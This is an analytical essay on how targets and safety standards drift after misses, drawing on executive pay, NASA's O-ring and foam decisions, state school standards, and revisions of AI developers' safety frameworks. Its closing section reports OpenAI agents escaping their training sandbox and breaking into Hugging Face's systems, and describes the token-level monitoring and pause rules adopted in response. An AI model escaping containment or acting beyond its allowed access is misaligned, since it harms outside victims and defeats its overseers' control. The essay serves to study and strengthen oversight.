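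An experiment at the Chilean company shows that lowering a target doesn't necessarily reduce effort. Bojilov and colleagues report that in 2013 Brahm and Poblete raised salespeople's goals for one type of product and lowered them for another. A lower goal can strengthen the incentive because each sale is a larger share of the goal. Ten more crates, for example, are 10% of a goal of 100 but 12.5% of a goal of 80. Salespeople whose supervisors didn't ratchet sold more of the product with the lower goal, but those whose supervisors ratcheted heavily sold less of it, presumably because they expected that beating an easy goal by a wide margin would bring the goal back up.

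### Relief after a failure

The most direct evidence on how people respond when they expect relief comes from tree planters. In experiments summarised by Bojilov and colleagues, Bellemare and Shearer (2014) and Shearer (2022) told workers that their pay per tree would rise if average productivity over a few days fell below a benchmark. In another version, they set the rate unusually high and told workers that it would fall if they earned too much. Effort fell by around 20%. In the first version, poor results brought better terms, as they do for a team that expects management to loosen a safety threshold after a failure. However, the planters knew the rule in advance and stood to gain within days, so the effect on an AI team that only suspects a reset could be much smaller.

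Company boards often change the result instead of the target. Kim and Shin, in *Enhanced Compensation Disclosure and Ex Post Discretionary Adjustments of Realized Performance*, found that firms often adjust earnings per share when they decide executives' bonuses. For example, a company might earn $1.90 a share against a target of $2.00. If the board excludes a restructuring cost of $0.15 a share, the result becomes $2.05 and the executives have met the original target. Some of these adjustments are fair, since executives may have had no control over the cost.

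The practice became more common after 2006, when new US rules made companies disclose more about their executives' pay. Earlier research had found that the rules reduced boards' flexibility, and boards may have used the later adjustments to regain some of it. Published safety thresholds could have the same side effect. A developer that would be embarrassed to raise a published limit of 2% may find it easier to change what it counts as an unauthorised action.

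Executives also have ways to avoid missing a goal. *Compensation goals and firm performance* (2016) found that far more firms beat their executives' pay goals by a small margin than fell short by a similar one. If results fell naturally around a goal, the two groups should be about the same size. The imbalance was especially large for earnings goals and where pay depended on a single goal. Chief executives who missed their goals were also more likely to lose their jobs, which gave them another strong reason to avoid a miss. If an AI developer's audits repeatedly found 19 or 20 unauthorised actions against a limit of 20, the results would deserve suspicion even if the limit had never moved.

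### Repricing share options

A share option gives an executive the right to buy a share at a fixed price, usually the market price on the day the company grants it. If the fixed price is $50 and the share falls to $30, the option is worth nothing at expiry even if the executive gets the share back up to $40. A board can *reprice* the option by lowering the fixed price to $30, which makes the same recovery worth $10 a share to the executive. Shareholders who bought at $50 get no similar adjustment, which is one reason many of them dislike repricing.

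Repricing restores the executive's incentive to raise the share price after a fall, but it weakens the incentive to avoid the fall. Suppose the share ends the first year at either $70 or $30, and after a fall has an even chance of recovering to $40. Without repricing, the executive gains $20 a share from a good first year and nothing from a bad one. With repricing, a bad first year is worth $5 a share on average, so the reward for avoiding it drops by a quarter, from $20 to $15.

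*On the Optimality of Resetting Executive Stock Options* (Acharya, John and Sundaram, 2000) concludes that some resetting is almost always optimal, even when executives expect it. How useful it is depends on how much outside events affect the share price, how much executives can influence the decision to reset, and what it would cost to replace them.

The evidence on actual repricing supports neither the view that it simply corrects for bad luck nor the view that powerful executives force it on weak boards. *Altering the Terms of Executive Stock Options* (Brenner, Sundaram and Yermack, 2000) found that repricing followed poor performance even after adjusting for industry performance, so boards were not just compensating for industry-wide slumps. But *Executive Stock Option Repricing, Internal Governance Mechanisms, and Management Turnover* (Chidambaran and Prabhala, 2003) found little sign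 that entrenched executives were behind it. The firms that repriced tended to be young and fast-growing and to have suffered a sudden shock, and they replaced their chief executives unusually often.

This is the best argument from pay for resetting after a failure, but it applies only if the old option no longer rewards improvement. A gate usually still does. A developer that holds its limit at 20 after a count of 31 can release the model once the count falls to 20, so the team still has a strong reason to fix the problem. Repricing is a closer comparison when a gate is so far out of reach that the team has given up, or when a target's date has already passed. Moving the date could then give people something to work for again without changing the limit on harm.

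Some British and Australian share plans tested a performance condition again after it was missed. If a company had not met the condition after three years, the plan might measure it again after four and five. This gave executives more chances and more time to earn the same award, although a plan that allowed it from the beginning did not reset anything. Investors objected that retesting paid executives for results they had not delivered in the period originally agreed.

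The 2020 pandemic was a better reason to change bonus targets, and some companies did so partway through the year. Lockdowns were evidence, independent of any company's results, that the old sales targets no longer measured how well executives had worked. But the same evidence would have justified higher targets at companies whose sales rose because people were at home. A board that corrected targets only where executives stood to lose their bonuses would be like the developer that looked for grading mistakes only among the 31 tasks that counted against it.

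### From pay to safety standards

The evidence that people hold back comes mainly from targets that move up. The warehouse experiments and the bank study are about people who expect success to make their work harder. The Chilean formula moves goals both ways, but the slowdown near the goal also concerns success. There is less evidence on targets that move down, and it is more varied. It includes the travel company's cautious cuts, the survey of well-performing firms, the tree planters, and boards that adjusted earnings or repriced options. Of these, only the tree-planting experiments measured how much effort fell when people expected failure to bring relief.

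The travel company's reluctance to lower targets gives little reason to expect the same of AI developers. A company that sets a sales target too low pays bonuses without getting extra sales in return, so it has a financial reason to resist. A developer benefits from loosening a safety limit because it can then release its model. Its incentives are closer to those of a board that likes its executives and pays them with shareholders' money.

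The arguments for repricing and for achievable goals apply more to deadlines and interim training targets than to a limit on unauthorised actions. A lower sales target is better if it makes people work harder, but a looser limit on unauthorised actions does not become safe because the team finds it more motivating.

The findings on pay would apply much more directly if a developer paid its executives a bonus for passing a safety gate. The executives would gain personally from results just inside the limit and from lenient choices about what to count. Someone who does not receive the bonus would need to run the audit and decide on any adjustments.

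These studies provide less evidence about how a reset affects later standards. The travel company's records link each target to the previous year's result, and the research on repricing is mostly about who reprices and why. Neither tracks a standard through several misses to test whether the first exception made the second easier to grant.

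## How repeated exceptions become the standard

Two official investigations reconstructed years of NASA's decisions about the same faulty space shuttle parts. This history shows how a standard can change after repeated misses, and it suggests that a standard can fall even when no bonus depends on it and no one is seeking an easier target.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), studied the shuttle that broke apart after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. She called what she found the *normalisation of deviance*, the process by which people in an organisation come to see departures from their own rules as normal. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

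1. Once people have allowed an exception, they judge later cases by comparison with it.
2. When no harm follows, they take this as evidence that the exception was safe.
3. So the *working standard*, the worst result they will accept in practice, falls while the written standard stays the same.

In the invented example of the 2% gate, suppose the developer grants a waiver to the agent with 31 unauthorised actions, and nothing bad happens after release. The next agent has 36. The written limit is still 20, but the reviewers compare 36 with 31, which turned out fine, and grant another waiver. Unlike the drift through noise described earlier, this can happen without a rule for moving the limit.

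Staff turnover doesn't necessarily stop exceptions from becoming the standard. In *System Effects*, a later chapter on the shuttle, Vaughan describes how newcomers may object at first but go along once colleagues explain the reasoning behind past decisions.

### The O-rings on Challenger

The shuttle's two booster rockets were made of steel segments. Two rubber O-rings, one behind the other, sealed each *field joint* between segments, and another pair sealed the joint at the nozzle. According to the 1986 report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, neither NASA nor its contractor Morton Thiokol expected hot gas to touch the rings.

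On the space shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, hot gas eroded a booster O-ring by 0.053 inches. NASA did not discuss the damage at the top-level review before the next flight. In February 1984, another flight returned with damaged rings in two joints. Thiokol, the booster manufacturer, calculated that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches and found in a laboratory test that a ring still sealed with 0.095 inches missing. Because of this margin of about 5%, NASA accepted erosion on the next flight. Within three years, the working standard had changed from allowing no damage to allowing up to 0.090 inches of erosion.

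In January 1985, on the coldest launch up to then, hot gas got past the first ring in a field joint. Thiokol told NASA that this was "not desirable but is acceptable". An 18-page analysis listed low temperature as a concern, but the one-page chart that reached the top-level review did not include it.

The worst damage came that April, in a nozzle joint. The first ring never sealed and lost 0.171 inches, nearly twice the supposed maximum, and the gas began to erode the second ring. Lawrence Mulloy, the NASA manager responsible for the boosters, imposed a *launch constraint* but then waived it for six flights in a row. NASA's definition kept a constraint in force until engineers had solved the problem or had good reason to think it would not occur on the coming flight.

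He told the Commission that a constraint meant checking whether the latest damage was "within our experience base". But every damaged ring added to that experience, so the check became easier to pass as the damage got worse. This is an almost literal example of the first premise.

Challenger's last flight was the seventh under the constraint. In December 1985 Thiokol asked NASA to close the O-ring problem in its tracking system, although a team was still looking for a solution. Brian Russell, the engineer who drafted the request, explained, "Because I was asked to do it." Five days before the launch, NASA staff marked the problem as closed. Mulloy said this was a mistake, but because of it the constraint did not come up at the final review. The constraint concerned the nozzle joint, and a field joint failed on Challenger, but enforcing the constraint would still have stopped the launch.

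### A gamble or a sincere belief

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, compared these decisions to Russian roulette, in which each survival made the next attempt look safer. Vaughan disagrees, writing that "No one was playing 'Russian roulette'" (quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*). In her view, people came to believe the rings were safe because of engineering analysis and the safe return of each flight.

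Vaughan argues that the warnings were hard to interpret at the time. Some were mixed, because a flight with damage would be followed by one with less or none. Others seemed too unusual to happen again. Eventually damage became so common that it looked like normal operation. After NASA raised the test pressure for the nozzle seals to 200 pounds per square inch, 88% of flights had nozzle-ring damage. The test caused some of this damage by blowing holes in the putty that protected the rings.

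The evidence for sincere belief is fairly good for some senior managers but much weaker for the engineers closest to the problem. Michael Weeks, who signed a 1983 waiver of the requirement for a backup seal, told the Commission that the boosters had seemed "one of the least worrisome things" in the programme. But Roger Boisjoly of Thiokol warned in July 1985 that a failure could cost lives, and his colleague Robert Ebeling began a report with "HELP!" that October.

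Managers were also under pressure to keep flying. Vaughan includes this in her explanation as a "culture of production" in which schedules and budgets counted alongside technical judgement. Normalisation can happen without such pressure, but Challenger doesn't show that normalisation alone would have been enough to cause the launch. The disagreement with Feynman matters for prevention. Expecting to answer for the result might stop managers who know they are gambling, but managers who sincerely think a flight is safe will launch unless someone can show them that they are wrong.

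### What 24 safe flights could show

The second premise can be checked with arithmetic. Before Challenger, the shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss. If each flight had the same risk p of a loss, independently of the others, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row was (1 − p)^24. That is 79% if p is 1%, and still 38% if p is 4%. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time:

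(1 − p)^24 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/24) ≈ 11.7%.

The true risk may have been far lower, but 24 safe flights could not by themselves rule out a risk of nearly 12% per flight. The same formula gives the bound for other runs:

| Safe flights in a row | Upper bound on the risk per flight |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 6 | 39% |
| 24 | 12% |
| 300 | 1% |

The shuttle's 24th safe flight lowered the 95% upper confidence bound on the risk of failure per flight only from 12.2% to 11.7%, so it should hardly have changed anyone's mind about that risk. The six flights that Mulloy allowed under waivers could not, on their own, rule out a risk as high as 39%.

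Even the 12% figure is too low for Challenger, because it assumes the same risk for every flight. Only four earlier flights had launched with their joints at 63°F or below, and Challenger's were at about 31°F.

Counting losses also ignores the damage to the rings, which was much more informative. All four of the cold flights had damaged field joints, compared with three of the 20 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance that all four cold flights would be among the seven with damage would be only about one in 300. The night before the launch, however, managers looked only at the temperatures of the flights with damage, which ranged from 53°F to 75°F and showed no pattern.

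If an AI developer made three releases under waivers without a catastrophe, the risk per release could still be as high as 63%. Small harms are easier to measure, because a released agent carries out many thousands of tasks and the developer can check a sample. But a low rate of small harms may provide little evidence of how likely a rare, large harm is.

### Foam on Columbia

In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after insulating foam from its fuel tank struck the wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes how foam loss had become accepted. The design rules said that the critical zone of the tank must not shed debris, yet photographs showed foam loss on 65 of the 79 missions with usable pictures. Engineers and managers came to see foam strikes as damage to repair between flights. They treated the strikes as "in-family", NASA's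 term for a problem it had met before and believed it understood.

Large pieces of foam had come off the tank's left bipod ramp on at least six earlier missions. NASA had noticed only four of these losses at the time, and four safe returns were weak evidence that the losses were harmless. Managers had classed the earlier losses they knew about as in-flight anomalies, but they declined to do so for the one in October 2002. That label would have required them to resolve the problem, or show it was harmless, before the next launch. Instead they allowed two more flights before an explanation was due, and Columbia was lost on the second.

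The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *History As Cause* (2003), a chapter of the same report, uses Vaughan's term for both accidents. Vaughan worked on the Board's staff, so the chapter isn't independent support for her theory, but the foam records would be troubling even if her theory were wrong. They also suggest that tighter safety oversight after a disaster may not last. According to Vaughan, NASA strengthened its oversight after Challenger, but budget cuts and a new run of safe flights then undid part of that work.

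### When the written standard falls

NASA kept its written rules on debris while its practice moved away from them, whereas some American states lowered their written standards for schools. The No Child Left Behind Act required states to bring all students to "proficient" in reading and mathematics by 2014, but let each state choose its own tests and decide what counted as proficient. Viadero (2009) reported in *NCES Finds States Lowered 'Proficiency' Bar* that most states were far from the goal five years before the deadline.

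The National Center for Education Statistics (NCES) compared the states' standards using a national test, the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP). *Mapping State Proficiency Standards Onto the NAEP Scales* (Buckley, 2011) explains the method with two states where 70% of eighth-graders passed the state reading test. Arizona's top 70% scored at least 241 on NAEP, so the state's pass mark was equivalent to 241. New Hampshire's top 70% scored at least 256, so its pass mark was harder to reach.

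*Mapping State Proficiency Standards Onto NAEP Scales* (Bandeira de Mello, Blankenship and McLaughlin, 2009) used this method for 2005 to 2007, and a later report with the same title (Bandeira de Mello, 2011) extended it to 2009. The table covers states that had substantially changed their tests, with each subject and grade in a state as a separate case.

| Period | Cases | Standard fell | Standard rose | No clear change |
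|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005–07 | 58 | 26 | 12 | 20 |
| 2007–09 | 34 | 5 | 21 | 8 |
| 2005–09 | 79 | 40 | 25 | 14 |

Mark Schneider, a former head of NCES, thought states were lowering their standards because the deadline was approaching. The first row fits this explanation, but the second doesn't, because the deadline was even closer by then and most of the changes raised standards. South Carolina accounts for four of the five falls. Falls still outnumbered rises over the whole period.

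NCES did not claim to know the states' motives, and a lower equivalent score doesn't prove that a state meant to make its test easier. Andrew Ho, a testing expert at Harvard, told Viadero that most states had not changed their pass marks, and that scores were moving faster on one test than on the other. An official in Wyoming, where the standard appeared to have dropped in both subjects, said that the old standard had been a high goal with no consequences for schools that missed it. For the new test, panels of teachers helped decide what work at each grade level should look like. Some of the old standards may have suited ambitious schools as goals but been too strict as a minimum for every child.

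In 2009, 35 of 50 states had fourth-grade reading standards below NAEP's "Basic" level. Standards later rose, and by 2022 a majority were at or above Basic, according to NCES's *An Early Look at How 2021–22 State Proficiency Standards Map Onto NAEP*. Route Fifty's *Responding to post-pandemic norms, more states are lowering test standards* (2024) reports that some states have more recently lowered theirs again.

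Oklahoma was among the states that raised their standards between 2007 and 2009. In 2024 it announced a 24-point rise since 2022 in the share of fourth-graders proficient in reading, but did not mention that it had lowered the standard. FutureEd's *The New NAEP Scores Highlight a Standards Gap in Many States* says that the 2024 results would have been no better than 2023's under the old standard. A lowered standard can therefore be raised again, and an outside test helps people notice when it falls, but NASA had no such test for its O-rings.

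### Telling learning from drift

Investigators studied the O-rings and the foam because both had destroyed shuttles, and this selection may make normalisation look more dangerous than it usually is. Vaughan notes that every mission had anomalies on many parts, so NASA must have accepted many that never hurt anyone. Suppose it had relaxed its standards for 200 parts and two of them caused disasters. An investigator who studied only those two would find normalisation both times, but might also have found it in the other 198. Measuring the danger would require comparing the 200 parts with similar ones for which NASA had kept the standard.

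According to Vaughan, NASA always stopped flying to fix problems that clearly threatened the shuttle, such as a cracked fuel duct in the main engine. But its standards fell for ambiguous problems that the shuttle seemed to tolerate.

Relaxing a rule can also be right. Debris damaged the shuttle on every flight, and NASA had to replace more than 300 tiles after the first flight. A literal ban on debris would probably have grounded the shuttle permanently, and the damage was not fatal on more than a hundred flights. A sensible revision might have allowed popcorn-sized pieces of foam but not briefcase-sized ones, after testing what damage each could do. NASA came to tolerate both sizes, largely because shuttles hit by pieces of either size had landed safely.

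One way to tell learning from drift is to see what happens when a prediction fails. Thiokol's engineers learned from later tests that a ring could lose 0.125 inches and still seal, which was a fair reason to accept more erosion than before. But the 0.171 inches lost in the nozzle joint contradicted their model, and a revised version had lowered the predicted maximum to 0.070 inches. Mulloy's explanation was that a weak leak test had failed to reveal a ring that could not seal. This may have been correct, but nobody mentioned the failed prediction at the top-level review that July, and flights continued.

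Another sign of drift is a change in what people measure safety against. Mulloy told the Commission that the field joints had a margin of about two and a half, because a ring could withstand losing 0.125 inches and the worst loss so far was 0.053. Earlier reviews had used the worst loss possible, which left a margin of only 5%. Better tests accounted for part of the increase, but most of it came from using the worst loss seen instead of the worst possible.

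An exception is also easier to judge if someone decided in advance what result would end it. A developer that grants a waiver at 31 unauthorised actions could commit in writing to withdrawing the model if a check after release finds more than a certain number. If the check finds more and the developer raises that number instead of withdrawing the model, the exception has started to become the standard.

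A developer could test whether an earlier waiver has become the standard by asking two groups of reviewers to assess the same agent, which took 36 unauthorised actions against a limit of 20. The developer would tell both groups about the limit but only one about the waiver. If that group approves the release much more often, and the waiver contained no new evidence about harm, the exception has become the standard.

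## How AI developers have changed their standards after misses

Changes to AI developers' standards are easier to trace than how NASA came to accept damaged parts, which took two official investigations to reconstruct. Developers publish their safety frameworks, so anyone who keeps an old version can compare it with the new one. The comparison shows what changed, but rarely whether the developer had missed the old standard before changing it.

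### What changes from one version to the next

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) is the most thorough comparison so far. It covers every public version of the frameworks that twelve developers published after the 2024 AI Seoul Summit. Only seven developers had issued more than one numbered or dated version, so the findings about change concern those seven.

Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve revisions, comparing each older version with the next and recording whether the developer had kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or relocated each commitment. A commitment could be anything the developer said it would do, intended to do or might do. New wording counted as a change only if it altered what the commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how binding it was, what the developer would disclose, or what followed from a result. Changing "will" to "may" counted, for example, but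 renumbering a section did not.

Developers had changed 306 existing commitments, and in 230 cases (75%) they had weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document.

| Developer | Existing commitments changed | Weakened, removed or moved | New commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 117 | 103 | 48 |
| xAI | 66 | 43 | 22 |
| Google DeepMind | 39 | 23 | 19 |
| OpenAI | 32 | 30 | 10 |
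| Meta | 24 | 11 | 57 |
| Naver | 15 | 11 | 9 |
| Microsoft | 13 | 9 | 8 |

The 75% excludes the new commitments in the last column. Counting them all as strengthenings would lower the share of weakenings to 48%. That would be too generous, since a new commitment might only state what a developer "may" do, but it does show that developers were adding commitments to their frameworks while weakening older ones. Zhu also counted a commitment as weakened if it was weakened in some ways and strengthened in others. Excluding those cases lowers the 75% to 70%.

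Anthropic's row covers only its two largest revisions. Some smaller revisions instead strengthened the policy. The version history in *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2026) shows that the company added a threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes in March 2025. In April 2026 it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports.

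Zhu also checked whether developers had told readers about the changes. Developers gave some explanation for revisions containing 392 changes. They left 30% of these changes out of the explanations, and for another 34% they named the general area but not what had changed or in which direction. Microsoft, for instance, had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, and changed this to at least every twelve. It described this in its changelog as "adjusting the update cadence".

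Developers failed to mention, or mentioned only vaguely, 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in 45 if every change were independent, but changes within one revision are not, so the result is less certain than that. Developers did not mention 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings at all, so most of the gap comes from vague mentions, which were more common for weakenings.

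The result on whether commitments became stronger or weaker is more reliable than the one on whether developers announced the changes. Claude models did the first round of coding and all the reliability checks, and Zhu settled the disputes, so no second person coded anything independently. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, two checking models agreed with Zhu at 0.92 on the direction of a change but only at about 0.6 on whether it was announced, which is below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. Anthropic makes Claude, so the coders might have favoured its policy, but the table doesn't suggest that they did.

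Zhu draws no conclusion about motive. Changelog writers may be more eager to describe the new parts. The count also excludes what happened before each revision, so it cannot distinguish resets from ordinary editing.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) noted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that some commitments had weakened "without clear justification". They scored the text of twelve frameworks, not the companies' conduct, against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The best framework scored 34%, and the median was 18%.

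Revisions are hard to judge partly because no company scored as high as 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. If a developer had said it would accept a one-in-100,000 yearly chance of a given disaster, a reader could ask whether a revised threshold still kept the risk below that figure. Without such a figure, a reader can see that the threshold changed but has no stated limit to judge the change against.

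### Three days late

A few revisions are described in enough detail to ask the questions from the opening section: would the developer have made the change if the model had passed, did it have evidence for the change apart from the miss, and did the change benefit the model that missed?

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, required it to evaluate its models every three months. In October 2024 the company disclosed that it had finished its latest evaluations three days late, and in the same announcement it extended the interval to six months. Anthropic said the delay had let its teams draw out the models' abilities more fully, and that a longer interval would avoid rushed, lower-quality work.

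The reason is reasonable, since a hurried evaluation may miss a dangerous ability. But Anthropic presented the longer interval as a way "to resolve this issue", so it probably would not have made this change if the evaluations had been on time. Its evidence also came from the miss, because the three extra days had improved the results. The change was at least not retroactive, since Anthropic had completed the late evaluations and applied the new interval only to those that followed.

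The size of the change is harder to defend. Anthropic missed the deadline by three days and moved it by about ninety days. In Weitzman's model, λ is the fraction of the gap by which a target moves, so λ would be about 30 here. A two-week grace period would have dealt with the problem described. There may have been other reasons for choosing six months, such as the staff time each round of evaluations takes, but Anthropic didn't give them.

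The same review found other shortfalls, which Anthropic handled differently. Some evaluations had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step. Anthropic kept the requirement to use them and began tracking the gaps. The old policy had also mentioned a safety margin, a sixfold "buffer" in scaling between the tested model and a dangerous one, but evaluations in one area had not been designed to establish it. Anthropic said its methods could not predict the margin with confidence, and noted this in the new policy.

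Anthropic also made a larger change in that revision, unrelated to any miss. In 2023 it had promised to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its ability to scale outpaced its safety procedures. Under the new text, if a model needed the stricter safeguards known as ASL-3 and they weren't ready, the company would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". Zhu found nothing in Anthropic's account of the revision that identified this change. No model had yet needed ASL-3, so the change didn't benefit any existing model. A developer can therefore do well on the questions about resets, which only help to detect excuses for a particular failure, and still have loosened a standard a great deal.

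When Anthropic rewrote the policy as version 3.0 in February 2026, it promised risk reports every three to six months, so the six-month interval did not lengthen further.

### Insiders and the ASL-3 security standard

Anthropic's ASL-3 Security Standard is meant to protect model weights from theft. Until May 2025 it explicitly excluded theft by "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees working for a government or under pressure from one. On 14 May Anthropic widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones, which it called a minor revision. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under ASL-3.

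The public doesn't know whether Anthropic would have met the old standard on that date. If not, the company avoided a miss by changing the standard just before the test; otherwise, the release didn't depend on the change. Economists' models treat a reset made before a test the same as one made after a miss, but the earlier reset is harder to spot because no failure is ever recorded.

The change is harder to defend because it covered a model that was about to be released, and because the version history describes the new exclusion without giving evidence about how likely insiders are to steal weights or how much damage they could do. On the other hand, Anthropic published a marked-up copy showing every edit, and most companies may be unable to meet a standard that includes capable insiders, since skilled employees need access to the systems that a thief would want to reach.

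A waiver would have been more convincing. Anthropic could have left the footnote as it was, released Claude Opus 4 while stating publicly that protection against insiders was not ready, and set a date for when it would be. The old requirement would then still have applied to the next model.

### When a developer can't rule a threshold out

In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a level called AI R&D-4, which broadly meant being able to do all the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Once a model reached that level, Anthropic's policy required an "affirmative case", a written argument about the risks of the model pursuing goals of its own and how the company had reduced them. Anthropic said that ruling out the level was becoming difficult and took "assessments that are more subjective than we would like".

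Anthropic did not change the threshold in response. It published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its users' or developers' work, as it had promised to do for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic thus did much of what it would have had to do if the model had crossed the threshold, without saying that it had. This is a sensible way to treat an unreliable test, because the report limited the damage if the judgement was wrong.

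Two weeks later version 3.0 replaced the whole policy. Its threshold for AI research referred to compressing two years of progress into one, and readers wondered whether this meant doubling the pace of progress or the productivity of researchers. In April Anthropic clarified that it meant the pace of progress.

If half of all progress came from researchers' work and half from additional computing power, a model that doubled researchers' productivity would speed up progress by only about 50%. Such a model would cross the threshold on the reading that Anthropic rejected, but not on the one it chose. The company said that neither of the two main edits in this revision significantly changed the substance. Zhu, who traced the same revision as a check on the method, counted five material changes, four weakenings and one addition.

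Still, the clarified threshold was not out of reach, since Anthropic declared that it had met it in the November filing that Zinner quotes.

Anthropic's revision of 26 May 2026, which changed its threshold for helping to produce novel chemical or biological weapons, is the easiest to misread. In June, in the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the threshold had not been crossed. A developer might do things in this order because it wanted to release a model despite a bad result, or because it had found a flaw in the wording and fixed it before the next evaluation, as it should.

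Anthropic said it changed the threshold to "better track the threat model of concern". A stricter threshold could also do that, so neither the date nor the explanation is enough to show that the change was a loosening. Because Anthropic published a redline, a reviewer with access to the June results could compare them with the old wording. If the models fell short of the old threshold too, the revision made no difference to their release.

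### Thresholds that lost their numbers

Anthropic's clarification made a threshold more exact, but several other revisions made thresholds vaguer, usually by removing a number. The examples below come from Zhu, who repeatedly found such changes among revisions to thresholds and triggers.

| Developer and date | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates" | "substantially accelerating from historical rates" |
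| Anthropic, February 2026 | Full assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute, or six months of further improvements | Risk reports every three to six months |
| Naver, 2026 | Evaluation every quarter, or sooner if performance rose sixfold | Separate criteria for context, use and impact |
| xAI, June 2026 | Dishonesty rate below one in two on MASK, a test of whether models lie | xAI judges whether each risk is acceptable |

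Google DeepMind's change affects the baseline as well as the "2x". The old baseline was fixed at 2020 to 2024, whereas "historical rates" could come to include later years. If AI speeds up research a little each year, DeepMind would then be judging each year against a history that includes the earlier speedups. NASA's Lawrence Mulloy had the same problem when he compared each damaged O-ring with the damage seen so far.

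DeepMind also narrowed the definition from a model that "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development to one that "has been used" to do so. A model that could double the pace of research, but that nobody had yet used that way, would have met the old definition but not the new one. This makes the threshold less useful as a warning.

DeepMind said it had "sharpened" its definitions. No miss was publicly known beforehand, so this probably wasn't a reset. The company's next revision strengthened ten existing commitments and weakened six, so it did not keep loosening its standards.

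Dropping a numerical threshold isn't always a loss. xAI's old limit was a poor standard because it allowed a model to be dishonest almost half the time, and Naver's sixfold rise in performance is a weak indicator of danger by itself. But outsiders could have checked whether xAI was meeting its old limit by running MASK on one of its models, and they can't check whether a result is "acceptable". xAI has never published an account of what it changed between versions or why.

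### Rules that follow competitors

In April 2025, OpenAI added a rule that lets it loosen its own safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). OpenAI must first confirm that the risks in the world have really changed, say publicly that it is making an adjustment, and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

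The argument for this clause is that holding a model back achieves little if attackers can already get the same help elsewhere. The clause is also better than an improvised reset because OpenAI wrote the conditions down before it needed them, and because a competitor's release is evidence that doesn't depend on how OpenAI's own model scored.

The argument is a problem because every company can use it in turn. In an invented example, three developers each allow unauthorised actions in 2% of tasks. The first releases an agent with a rate of 6%. The second raises its limit to 5%, which is still more protective than the first developer's rate. The third developer's 2% limit now looks strict compared with both rivals, so it moves to 4%. Each can say that its own step added little to the risk, but the industry's average has risen from 2% to 5%. Only the first developer has to miss its own limit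 for this to happen.

Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors in this way could weaken standards across the industry over time. Zhu found that under its 2025 revision, DeepMind, like OpenAI, can consider how much risk a model adds to what competitors have already released.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI's clause soon after it appeared. Critics could find the clause easily because OpenAI had listed it in its changelog. Two other changes attracted less notice, and neither appears in the changelog's twelve items. OpenAI had promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" to its models for testing, but the new version left outside evaluation to OpenAI's discretion. The new version also added a footnote under which models derived from one below the High threshold, for example by further training or compression, would not ordinarily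 need extra safety measures.

### What OpenAI stopped after the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI, by contrast, stopped work and made its requirements stricter after its failures in the summer of 2026. Almost none of this would count in Zhu's 75%, which measures changes to published frameworks, not to how a company operates. That figure could therefore make developers look more lenient than they have been in practice.

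The failure also differed from a late evaluation because OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems and the public knew about it. A developer that ignored such an event would have had to explain itself to victims, customers and regulators, whereas hardly anyone would have noticed whether Anthropic kept or dropped its three-month interval. Developers may loosen standards after harmless misses and tighten them after harmful ones, but there are too few cases to be sure, and a developer that quietly tightened a rule after a harmless miss would be easy to overlook.

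The model involved in the Hugging Face breach had not been monitored. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI first halted work in its research clusters in which frontier models could run code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed these projects one at a time before letting them resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The largest planned run was paused for longer, and OpenAI restarted it on 28 August under new safety and security requirements.

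These pauses gave teams a reason to meet the standard. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* that people had to pause their work for "as long as it takes" for their training runs to meet the requirements. Unlike the managers in Weitzman's model, a team that fell short could not expect an easier target later. It could shorten the delay only by fixing its environment.

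The new monitoring checks models' internal activity at every token, the small unit of text a model produces at each step. Help Net Security reports that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. It is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This rule puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue, unlike NASA's reviews before Challenger, where engineers in effect had to show that a launch was unsafe.

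Some evidence suggests that the monitoring works. OpenAI tested the new system by replaying records of the July attack. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain them, and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This was an easy test, though, because OpenAI already knew what the attack looked like when it expanded the system.

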